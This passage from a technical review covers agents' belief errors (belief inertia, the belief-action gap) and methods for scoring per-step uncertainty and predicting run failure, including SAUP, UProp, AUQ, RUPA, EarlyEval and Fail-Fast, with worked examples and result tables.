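To measure what the agent believed at a given moment, they added a yes/no question to its history, such as whether a key is in a box. They then read the model's raw scores (logits) for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the history contains, so they subtracted the same difference computed with no history:

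β = (score for yes − score for no, with the history) − (score for yes − score for no, without it)

Wang and colleagues multiplied β by +1 if the true answer was yes and by −1 if it was no. A positive result means that the belief agrees with the environment, and a larger one suggests a more confident belief. Suppose the key is in the box, so the true answer is yes, and the scores for yes and no are 4.0 and 2.5 with the history and 3.0 and 1.0 without it. Then β is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. This counts as a wrong belief even though the model still prefers "yes", because β measures how the history shifted the scores rather than which answer the model prefers. To test the probe, they compared its results with what the agent wrote next in 100 sampled cases. The two agreed in 96% of the cases where the agent's text implied "no" and 92% of those where it implied "yes".

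They then collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation and probed the relevant belief at three points:

1. Before the action, the value was close to zero, so the agent had no strong opinion.
2. After the action but before its result, the agent had a strong and wrong belief.
3. After the result arrived, the value rose slightly but stayed negative.

The agent therefore had a wrong expectation about its own action and kept it after seeing the result, which Wang and colleagues call *belief inertia*. A long history was not the main cause, because 95% of the cases persisted when the agent saw only its last two turns. However, Wang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent ignored observations, which partly explains why the wrong belief remained at the third point. The more informative finding is that the error appeared between the action and its result.

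To test whether the belief caused the failures, they added a description of the true state to the history in the same cases. The probed beliefs became correct and success rates rose markedly, both for agents trained on expert runs and for those trained by reinforcement learning. This shows that the agents could often finish the task once they had the right facts, but not that they could have worked those facts out from the observation.

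Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write three things before each action: what it expected its last action to do, whether the observation confirms this, and a revised summary of the situation. The summary replaces most of the history. The model already has the new observation in its prompt when it writes the estimate, so the estimate is not a blind prediction. The table gives success rates with and without the remedy on tasks in scenarios absent from training.

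| Model and method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompting only (ReAct) | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 44.0 → 49.3 | 19.4 → 36.9 | 42.9 → 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

The gains averaged 10.4 points for the trained agents and 3.3 points for DeepSeek V3.2. In the first row, the improvement on VirtualHome is one task out of 125.

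Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on 49.8% of tasks with Estimate-Verify-Update and 47.6% without it. When prompted to reflect several times instead, it used more reasoning tokens than with Estimate-Verify-Update but succeeded on only 46.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent asked only to reconsider may keep its earlier belief, while one that has written down an expectation can compare it with the result. The written comparison could also give a monitor a sign of trouble that the action's tokens lack, but they tested the method only as a way to raise success rates.

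### Right beliefs and wrong actions

Supplying the true state helps only if the agent then acts on it. Okcu and colleagues tried to separate how much an agent loses by not knowing its state from how much it loses by choosing badly given what it knows. They collected 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b in their grid world, with 3,194 decisions. A probe on the model's activations assigned a probability to each possible state. A second model, fitted to the agent's choices, estimated how much the agent valued each state.

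Suppose the probe gives 60% to the agent being in cell A and 40% to cell B. In A, moving right is worth 1 point and moving down is worth nothing, and in B the values are reversed. Under this belief, moving right has an expected value of 0.6 and moving down 0.4. An agent that moves down therefore loses 0.2 compared with the best single choice, which is the *belief-action gap*. An agent that knew its cell would earn 1 point, so the value of knowing the state is the 0.4 difference between that and the best choice under uncertainty. The two add up to the total regret of 0.6.

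For each decision, Okcu and colleagues computed these quantities for the action they forced the model to choose before it could reason and for the action it chose after reasoning.

| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap made up 69% of the regret before reasoning and 46% after it. By this measure, much of the loss came from acting against available information, and reasoning reduced that part. The probed belief also became vaguer, so the improvement did not come from a more precise belief about the grid.

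These sizes are rough, partly because the researchers fitted a separate value model for each column and the units may not match. On states it had not seen, the value model predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the apparent gap may be error in the value model. The vaguer belief is also ambiguous, because the prompt prints the whole grid, including the agent's position. The probe may locate the agent less accurately after reasoning only because the position is harder to read from those activations.

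The paper's evidence on confidence is more direct. In 95 of the runs, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose an action. The average probability it gave to the action it finally took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 45 decisions, they also asked the model about the grid before and after its preference had settled. Its answers were 82.8% accurate before and 83.0% after, so the model had become much surer of its action without describing its surroundings any better.

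In another test, they paired the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from a different decision that had led to a different action. The model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the one it had originally chosen for the grid in the prompt. In the earlier example, the model likewise acts on the sentence "the file was moved" even when the environment contradicts it.

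### Agents that write down their beliefs

If an agent's belief stays implicit, neither the agent nor a monitor can easily see how certain that belief is. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that agents lack a summary of their history that keeps everything relevant to the next decision (a "sufficient statistic"), and that reasoning over the raw log cannot replace it. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write an approximation of this summary.

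Their agent consists of two copies of the same model. After each observation, the first copy updates a list of short claims about the environment, such as where an exit leads. It gives each claim one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" down to "doubtful" and "unknown". The second copy chooses the next action using the goal, this list and the latest observation, without seeing the full history.

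The two copies train together by reinforcement learning. The acting copy earns a reward only if the run succeeds. The belief-writing copy also earns a reward for success, along with rewards for using the full range of labels, making claims that match the true state of the game, and keeping the list up to date. The reward for keeping the list up to date is the share of new facts it recorded multiplied by the share of its claims that are not out of date. If it records three of four new facts and one of its ten claims is out of date, it earns 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judges whether the claims are true and how well the list is updated.

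Singh and colleagues trained on one type of text adventure, Quest, and tested on that type and two others. The table shows average success rates over the three games.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Belief writer frozen while the acting copy trains | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain summary in place of labelled claims | 39.4 | 45.3 |
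| Ordinary agent with reinforcement learning, full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |

Reducing the seven labels to two lowered performance by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 14 with the larger one. The plain-summary version also used a frozen writer, so it is most fairly compared with the frozen version, which did about 11 to 12 points better. Gradations of certainty therefore seem to help the agent choose. But on the cooking game with Qwen3-4B, the full method did worse than the ordinary trained agent, succeeding on 69.0% of tasks compared with 75.5%.

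Singh and colleagues also tested whether the labels were calibrated, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if not). The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a run to 0.28 by step 14. The paper describes this as well calibrated and below the chance level of 0.25, but 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 that always guessing 50% would get.

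The scoring is partly at fault because it assigns "unknown" a probability of about zero, although the label is supposed to mean that there is no evidence either way. In the early steps, 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" were true, and each true one received the maximum penalty. The labels at the top of the scale were more reliable. The judge model found at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones to be true.

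A label can be wrong if the belief writer misreads what happened. In the file example, a writer that noticed the failure line could mark the move as "doubtful", and the agent could then check the folder, but a writer that missed the line could mark it as "confirmed", and the acting copy would have no reason to check. Training the writer to avoid this mistake required the true state of the game, which is easy to get in a text adventure. The true state of a company's servers is much harder to get.

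*EvoBelief* (2026) proposes a way to correct an agent's beliefs without retraining the model. The agent keeps two records outside the model, one of its current situation and one of how the environment works. When an outcome contradicts a prediction, the agent forms hypotheses about the cause that later evidence can refute. The method still depends on the agent noticing the contradiction, which agents failed to do in the cases of belief inertia.

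### Beyond small models and text worlds

Most of this evidence comes from small models or simple settings. The agents trained by Wang and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and worked in text simulations of homes, science experiments and adventure games. Okcu and colleagues used one model on one fully observable 9×9 grid. The snowballing experiments tested larger models, but mostly on short questions.

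The smaller gains for DeepSeek V3.2 could mean that stronger models suffer less from belief inertia. But Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen models to use the method and only prompted DeepSeek, so the models differ in both size and how they learned the method. Training a larger model with the same procedure would help separate these two effects.

Benchmarks with more realistic tools show similar mistakes. *STT-Arena* (2026), which changes the environment while an agent is working, names "stale-state execution" as a dominant failure. In one case, an agent keeps requesting a route after a blockage closes it. In another, an agent successfully reallocates resources but never checks whether they cover the full demand. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that agents often assume an environment starts empty or in its default state, and so buy products the user already has.

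These examples make it unlikely that the problem occurs only in toy environments. But when an agent buys a second copy of something, we can't tell from the transcript how confident the model was in its tokens, or whether its activations contained signs of uncertainty.

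## The proposal to carry per-step uncertainty forward

An agent can be unsure at step 3 and quite sure at step 30, because by then its history states the doubtful claim as fact. A monitor that checks only the latest step would miss the earlier doubt. Several research groups have therefore proposed scoring the uncertainty of every step and combining the scores into one for the whole run.

### Ways to combine step scores

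Each of these methods needs a step measure, which gives an uncertainty score u for every step, and an aggregation rule, which combines the scores. The step measure can be token-level confidence, verbal confidence or disagreement between samples. Suppose an agent's uncertainty over five steps is 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Aggregation rule | Score for the run |
|---|---|
| Last step | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.22 |
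| Root mean square (the square root of the average squared score) | 0.33 |
| Highest step | 0.70 |
| One minus the product of the confidences (1 − u) | 0.80 |

The uncertainty at the last step does not reflect the doubt at step 3. The average reflects it less as the run gets longer, and falls to 0.11 if the agent takes 45 more steps at 0.1. The risk computed from the product grows with run length. It is 99.8% for the 50-step run, but it would be 99.5% for a 50-step run with no doubtful step.

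The product rule gives the probability that some step fails, provided each step's confidence is right and the steps succeed or fail independently. The other rules give scores that are meant only for ranking runs, not as probabilities.

### Weighting steps by the agent's situation

The same doubt may matter more at one step than at another. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps at which the agent seems to have strayed from the task. Their score for a run of N steps is

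U = √( (1/N) × Σ (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)² ),

where Uᵢ is the average log-probability of the words in the agent's thought and action at step i, and Wᵢ is the weight. If the uncertainties at two steps are 0.2 and 0.4, equal weights give 0.32. Doubling the weight of the first step raises the score to 0.40.

The weights depend on two distances, one between the question and the run so far, and one between the agent's action and the observation it got back. A small language model trained on question answering computes both. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from imperfect signals, then estimates whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track. Training the hidden Markov model requires runs that people have labelled with these states.

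Zhao and colleagues tested ReAct agents that answered questions using web or Wikipedia searches. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Method | HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA, GPT-4o | MMLU, Llama 3 8B | MMLU, GPT-4o | StrategyQA, Llama 3 8B | StrategyQA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final step only | 0.664 | 0.772 | 0.555 | 0.607 | 0.554 | 0.710 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.717 | 0.782 | 0.624 | 0.612 | 0.584 | 0.723 |
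| All steps, learned weights | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.669 | 0.626 | 0.787 | 0.809 |

Weighting all steps equally beat using the final step alone in every column, by 0.005 to 0.069. Learned weights added much more on StrategyQA but did slightly worse than equal weights on HotpotQA with GPT-4o. The comparison includes no score built from the distances alone, so much of the gain on StrategyQA could come from detecting irrelevant search results rather than from the agent's uncertainty.

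### Separating inherited uncertainty from present uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, object that SAUP needs labels from the domain where it will be used. Their method needs none and starts from information theory. For the agent's decision yₜ at step t of task x, they split the total uncertainty into two parts:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + Σ I(yₜ ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), summed over all earlier steps i.

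The first part is the entropy that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed, which is what an ordinary step score measures. The second part is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones, which is how much knowing them reduces the uncertainty about this one.

Suppose an agent edits one of two configuration files, each with probability one half, and then always restarts the program that reads the file it edited. Once it has chosen a file, the restart is certain, so the first part is zero. At the start of the task, the two programs are equally likely to be restarted, so the second decision has one bit of total uncertainty, all inherited from the first decision.

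Computing the inherited part exactly would require exploring every possible run. UProp approximates it as follows:

1. The agent samples ten possible decisions at the current step.
2. It picks one at random, carries it out and samples ten more at the next step, continuing until the run ends.
3. The method compares the ten samples at each earlier step with the one the agent followed. The more they differ, the more uncertainty the later decisions inherit.
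4. It adds both parts over all steps, adjusts for the length of the run and averages the result over ten runs.

Duan and colleagues present the sum in step 4 as an estimate of the run's total entropy, but it counts some uncertainty twice. The agent in the example has only two possible runs, each with probability one half, so the run's entropy is one bit. The sum is two bits, one for the choice of file and one for the restart. It is safer to read UProp as a score that counts an early choice again at every later step that depends on it.

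They also found that the inherited part makes up most of the uncertainty after the first few steps. The formula may cause some of this. As printed, it adds about 7 units for each earlier step even when all ten samples at that step are identical, so the inherited part grows with the step number.

The tests covered operating-system tasks from AgentBench and questions from StrategyQA, with five models including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. On AgentBench, UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simple method, which averaged entropy across steps. On StrategyQA, the averages were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its AUROC on AgentBench by 4.4 to 6.7 points. However, this reduced version averaged 0.718, below the simple entropy average, so UProp's 2.3-point advantage over that average is a fairer measure of the gain.

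For a 20-step task, the method needs 2,000 sampled decisions and ten complete runs, each of which acts on the environment. Running the task ten times is acceptable in a sandbox but not when the agent is sending emails.

### Keeping doubts in the agent's memory

In the file example from the previous section, the sentence "the file was moved" stayed in the history and the agent built on it. A written doubt should stay there too. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called AUQ. At every step, the agent states its action, its confidence c from 0 to 1 and a short explanation of any concerns, and all three stay in its memory with the observation. The method has no formula for combining the scores, because the language model reads its earlier doubts and adjusts its next action and confidence.

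The confidence also works as a trigger. If c falls below a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, the agent reconsiders before it acts. It samples three new proposals, each written in response to its own explanation of what might be wrong. Each candidate action a then gets the score

S(a) = (1/3) × (sum of the confidences of the proposals that chose a).

If two of three proposals choose "open the drawer" with confidences 0.9 and 0.8, and the third chooses "open the fridge" with 0.95, the drawer scores 0.57 and the fridge 0.32. The agent picks the drawer, but because 0.57 is below the threshold of 0.8, it loads its full history instead of the usual last five steps and reconsiders once more. Any disagreement among the three proposals triggers this reconsideration, since two proposals can score at most 0.67.

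Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and research questions. They measured calibration on the first two, scoring each run by either its last or its lowest step confidence. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate.

| Version | ALFWorld, last step | ALFWorld, lowest step | WebShop, last step | WebShop, lowest step |
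|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReAct agent | 0.306 | 0.255 | 0.335 | 0.329 |
| Doubts kept in memory | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.185 | 0.138 |
| Reconsidering below the threshold | 0.205 | 0.131 | 0.209 | 0.262 |
| Both | 0.174 | 0.093 | 0.188 | 0.210 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping doubts in memory. Adding the trigger improved calibration in one column and made it worse in the other three, perhaps because the agent replaces its original doubt with the higher confidence it states after reconsidering. The versions also act differently and may succeed at different rates. An overconfident agent that starts to succeed more often becomes better calibrated even if its stated confidence stays the same, so the table cannot show how much the stated confidence improved.

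AUQ has the same limit as the labelled beliefs in Agent-BRACE, because an agent that overlooked the failed move has no uncertainty about it to record.

### Following the links between steps

The methods so far treat a run as a sequence, but the step that matters most for a decision may not be the previous one. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) represent a run as a graph. Their method, RUPA, links the current step to an earlier one if, for example, the agent repeats itself, the current step extends the earlier one, or the earlier observation reported a failure. It finds these links by comparing texts and searching for cue words such as "verify", "instead" or "traceback".

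An agent's own steps get an initial uncertainty from the entropy of their text. Observations get theirs from visible trouble, such as a failed command or an empty reply. The method then computes three quantities:

- The weight of a link to step i is w = ρ × r × 0.8^(age − 1), where r is a fixed strength for that type of link (0.95 for repetition, 0.85 for failure reports, 0.35 for the previous step). The factor ρ is larger for types of link whose strength varies more across past runs, and the age is the number of steps back.
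- The historical risk H is 0.7 times the weighted average of the scores at the linked steps, plus 0.3 times an average of all earlier scores that favours recent ones. If a step has drifted from the user's goal, an extra term raises the weighted average.
- The score of the current step is R = U + H, where U is its own uncertainty.

Suppose the previous step scored 0.2 and a command that failed three steps ago scored 0.9. If ρ is 1, their weights are 0.35 and 0.54 (0.85 × 0.64), and the weighted average is 0.63, compared with 0.47 if the scores were weighted only by age. In the file example, the word "failed" in the script's output could create such a link even if the agent overlooked it. A harmless log line that mentions an error could do the same.

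Ma and colleagues tested six open-weight models on τ²-bench, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and questions for general assistants (GAIA). The table shows AUROC averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Entropy over the run | SAUP | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
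| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the highest average for every model, but the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. With gpt-oss-120B, RUPA scored 0.500 on Terminal-Bench, which is no better than guessing, and 0.577 on τ²-bench, where UProp reached 0.716. SAUP beat the simple entropy score by only 0.004 to 0.050. Ma and colleagues re-implemented SAUP and UProp because neither had official code, so their results may understate how well those methods can do.

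In an ablation with MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the real links with random ones lowered AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, so the links seem to carry information. But each step's score adds the step's own uncertainty to an average of earlier scores, so scores tend to rise during a run even if every step is equally uncertain. Lin and colleagues warn that a score that depends on length can look predictive just because longer runs fail more often.

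### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

A person deciding whether to interrupt an agent may need a probability of failure, not only a ranking. Lin and colleagues use the example of a fair coin to show why multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong probability, even if every step confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a run has two steps and succeeds only if both do. In one environment, both steps need the same server, which is up half of the time. In another, both steps need a file that only one of them can open, and each gets it half of the time. The agent sees nothing that reveals whether the server is up or which step will get the file.

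| Environment | Heads | Tails | Calibrated confidence at each step | Product | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared server | Both steps succeed | Both steps fail | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Contested file | Only step 1 succeeds | Only step 2 succeeds | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The confidences are identical in both environments, so any rule that uses only these numbers, such as taking the average or the highest score, gives the same answer in both and cannot be calibrated for both. SAUP's distances and RUPA's links add the kind of information that could in principle distinguish such cases.

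For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact answer requires the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1−p₁)) × √(p₂(1−p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 1/2, the chance is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1.

If errors compound, step outcomes are positively correlated. For a given error rate at each step, the errors then fall in fewer runs, so multiplying the per-step success rates underestimates how often a whole run succeeds. Suppose each of two steps fails in 10 out of 100 runs. If the failures are independent, about 19 runs contain at least one. If the same 10 runs fail at both steps, only those 10 contain a failure.

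Multiplication does work if each factor is the right one. The chain rule of probability gives the exact chance of success R for a run of T steps:

R = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T),

where λₜ is the chance that step t fails given that every earlier step succeeded. In the shared-server case this is 1/2 × 1, and in the contested-file case it is 1/2 × 0. But an agent that has made an unnoticed mistake cannot condition on a clean record, because it doesn't know whether it has one. Estimating λₜ from past runs also becomes harder at later steps, because fewer and fewer runs still have a clean record.

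All of this assumes that a failed step ruins the run, which is often false for agents that retry a failed command. Lin and colleagues therefore consider counting a step as successful if the run can still succeed after it. Under this definition, step 1 always fails in the contested-file case, because the run fails whichever step gets the file. A confidence of 1/2 is then no longer calibrated, and the contradiction disappears.

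However, nobody can observe this label while the agent is working, because that would require knowing whether the run can still succeed. The new label also doesn't fix the shared-server case. Both steps there still succeed on heads and fail on tails, so 1/2 is calibrated at each step and the product is still 1/4, although the run succeeds with probability 1/2. With this definition, the probability at the last step is already the probability that the run succeeds, so there is no need to multiply the step probabilities. A monitor needs to estimate the run's probability of success directly from the run so far.

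### How strongly step errors correlate

The size of this problem depends on the correlation. Lin and colleagues measured it in ALFWorld, where a built-in planner can calculate how many steps remain to the goal. They ran Qwen3.5-9B for 512 attempts and Llama-3.1-8B for 416, covering 134 games with up to 50 steps each. They calculated the correlation between success at one step and success at every earlier step, comparing attempts at the same game so that differences in difficulty would not inflate it.

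| What counts as a successful step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets no further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The action is admissible | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| The agent gets closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

Only the correlation of 0.021 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation depends on the definition of success, and the most lenient definition is nearly uninformative because almost every step meets it.

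Even a weak correlation can matter in a long run. With the lenient definition, Qwen's correlation over all games together was 0.079. At step 20, the product of the average success rates was 0.490, but 62.2% of the runs still had a clean record. At step 50 the figures were 0.139 and 27.4%. Lin and colleagues derive the reason. If pₖ is the overall success rate at step k, and Rₖ₋₁ is the share of runs that were clean until then, the success rate among clean runs exceeds pₖ by

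ρ × √(pₖ(1−pₖ)) × √((1−Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

With ρ = 0.1 and pₖ = 0.9, this is 0.01 when 90% of runs are clean and 0.06 when 20% are.

In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, and the correlation was close to zero in three of four conditions. In the fourth, where the model solved maths problems in one shared context, it was 0.089, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.159. This is weak evidence, because Lin and colleagues ran four tests and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

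The product of the step confidences was still badly wrong in these chains, mainly because the confidences were too high. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 at the individual steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. In the maths condition, overconfidence at the steps contributed 0.468 to the gap between the product and the true success rate, while the correlation term was only 0.048. A learned rule that combined the same confidences without modelling correlation removed most of the error.

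In ALFWorld, the agents' step confidences were too low, which lowers their product further. This product ranked the Qwen runs no better than a count of the steps taken so far, and it ranked the Llama runs worse than the count did.

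## The proposal to learn a predictor of the final outcome

Combining step confidences with a formula requires assumptions about how errors at different steps are related. An outcome predictor avoids these assumptions by learning from finished runs how often runs that began like the current one succeeded.

### The chance of success from here

In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on. If a run earns one point for success and nothing for failure, its value is the probability that it will succeed. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write this value at step t as

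qₜ = P(Y = 1 | Hₜ),

where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and Hₜ is the history so far. One could measure it by restarting the same agent many times from the same prefix and counting the successes. The value therefore depends on the agent as well as the prefix, because a stronger model might rescue a run that a weaker one would lose.

The value can rise or fall during a run, but at each step it must equal the average of its possible values at the next step. In the earlier file example, the chance that the agent's next action will be right is 0.686 before the script runs. After the output appears, the chance is 0.98 if the move worked, which happens 70% of the time, and 0 if it failed, so the average is still 0.686. A predictor that reads the failure line would have information that the agent's constant token-level confidence does not reflect.

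### What the predictor learns from

The simplest method labels every prefix of a run with the run's final result. If ten training runs share the same first five steps and four of them succeed, the best prediction for that prefix is a 0.4 probability of success. Labelling the early steps of a failed run "failure" is therefore correct on average, even if those steps contain no mistake. However, a single distant result is a noisy label, so the method needs many runs.

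Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, instead trains each estimate towards the estimate at the next step and uses the real result only at the end. Suppose 20 runs reached a common state B and 15 of them succeeded. Only one of the 20 passed through an unusual state A first, and it failed. Final-result labels give A a value of 0, while temporal-difference learning gives it 0.75, the value of B. The temporal-difference value is better if the route to B doesn't affect what happens afterwards, but worse if the predictor's input leaves out something important about the route, such as a failed file move.

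Step labels show whether each action was good, rather than whether the run succeeded. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for every step of 1,000 runs. Between 26% and 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct, depending on the benchmark, and 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong. Step labels can locate a mistake, but these runs needed 8,509 of them, and two people labelled each run.

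A progress score measures how much of the task the agent has finished. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) computes one for coding agents by replaying the agent's commands up to a given step and running the tests that a correct fix should make pass. If one of four of these tests passes, the score is 0.25. The score gives the predictor information at many points in the run, and a program can compute it without human labels. Computing it requires the benchmark's tests, so a live monitor has to estimate it from the agent's text.

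### Predictors that read the record of actions

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each message in a run to a type of activity, such as "search" or "edit". They build a state machine with one state for each activity and count what agents did after each one. Suppose that after a search, agents opened a file 60 times, searched again 30 times, edited 6 times and never submitted. Adding one to every count avoids zero probabilities and makes the probability 61/100 for opening a file and 1/100 for submitting. The surprise of an action is −log₂ of its probability, which is 0.7 bits for opening a file and 6.6 bits for submitting.

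Their classifier uses the average and highest surprise, the change between the two halves of the run, and other features such as how often errors occurred in each state. It combines many small decision trees and was trained on 80% of the runs and tested on the rest. On complete runs, its AUROC was 0.941 for the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, 0.903 for web tasks and 0.799 for coding runs from SWE-agent. Using run length alone gave 0.659 on the coding runs, so the pattern of activities adds information beyond length.

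In a cross-validated test on the coding runs, the AUROC was 0.722 with features from the first half of each run and 0.784 with the whole run. Cho and colleagues describe this as keeping 92% of the AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5, so the advantage over guessing is a more informative measure, and it was about a fifth smaller with only the first half. The halfway point also isn't known until a run ends, so a live monitor couldn't use it as a cutoff.

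They built a live monitor from two rules, based on how often the agent repeats cycles of activity and how many different states it visits. On average, it fired 32% of the way through the coding runs. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, but 84.3% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would be right almost as often. It follows that the monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. When used to rank runs about a third of the way through, the features had an AUROC of 0.66, which is better than guessing but far below the full-run results.

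*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) predicts the outcomes of agent runs to make benchmarks cheaper, stopping each run once its result seems clear. From each prefix of a run, it computes 115 features of the agent's behaviour, such as counts of edits and repeated actions, and 320 that summarise the text. When a benchmark has reference solutions, another 82 features describe the solution and the agent's overlap with it. A run of T steps has T + 1 prefixes, including the empty one. Each prefix is labelled with the run's final result and weighted by 1/(T + 1), so every run counts equally.

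One tree-based classifier looks for signs of success and another for signs of failure. A method called Platt scaling converts each raw score s into a probability,

p = σ(a × logit(s) + b),

where σ is the logistic function, logit is its inverse, and a and b are numbers fitted on runs set aside for the purpose. The run stops when either probability reaches a threshold.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on more than 21,000 runs, each time leaving one agent out of training. Each benchmark included 16 to 37 agents, using models from families such as Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek. On Terminal-Bench, they also removed every training run that shared the tested agent's model or, in a separate test, its harness.

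| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Failure predictions that were right | Success predictions that were right | Average change in an agent's measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 96.7% | 93.9% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 89.4% | 82.7% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar harness | 0.85 | 17.7% | 91.8% | 69.0% | 2.0 points |
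| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23.0% | 96.6% | None made | 0.9 points |

They used these same results to choose each threshold, taking the lowest one that kept the change in the last column to about two points, so the savings may be somewhat overstated. With an unfamiliar harness, predictions of success with a stated probability of at least 0.85 were right only 69% of the time, so the probabilities were no longer accurate when the agent changed.

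On SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the behavioural features cut the steps saved from 26.0% to 16.4%, while leaving out the reference solution cut them only to 24.7%. But the other agents in the training data had attempted the same tasks, so the predictor could also learn how hard each task was. The method needs finished runs on the same tasks, which would not exist for a new task.

### A monitor for runs in progress

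Wang and colleagues tested their monitor, Fail-Fast, on tasks absent from its training data. They ran Qwen3.6-27B 11 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and used 350 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. The monitor is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. It reads the issue, the last eight steps and the latest step that produced a patch. Its training loss has three parts:

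L = L(final result) + 0.5 × L(progress) + 0.25 × [−log σ(s₊ − s₋)].

In the last part, s₊ and s₋ are the monitor's scores for a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, taken at a similar point in the run. This part is small when the successful attempt has the higher score, so it trains the monitor to distinguish between attempts rather than tasks. Wang and colleagues report that the progress target consistently helped, but a similar target based on tests that should keep passing did not.

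At each step, a logistic regression combines the predicted result, the estimated progress and the position in the run. Fail-Fast stops a run only after enough steps point to failure. It never stops one in the first 20 steps, in runs of up to 100, because early estimates are noisy. The researchers set the threshold to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. They compared Fail-Fast with AgentStop, which uses token probabilities, token counts and repeated steps, and with a rule based only on the number of steps. Each table cell gives the share of failed runs caught, then the share of tokens saved.

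| Agent's model | Fail-Fast | AgentStop | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7%, 15.7% | 35.1%, 10.2% | 34.7%, 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5%, 20.4% | 21.0%, 12.5% | 19.8%, 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.2%, 14.6% | 23.8%, 10.3% | 20.8%, 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7%, 16.0% | Not applicable | 17.8%, 12.0% |

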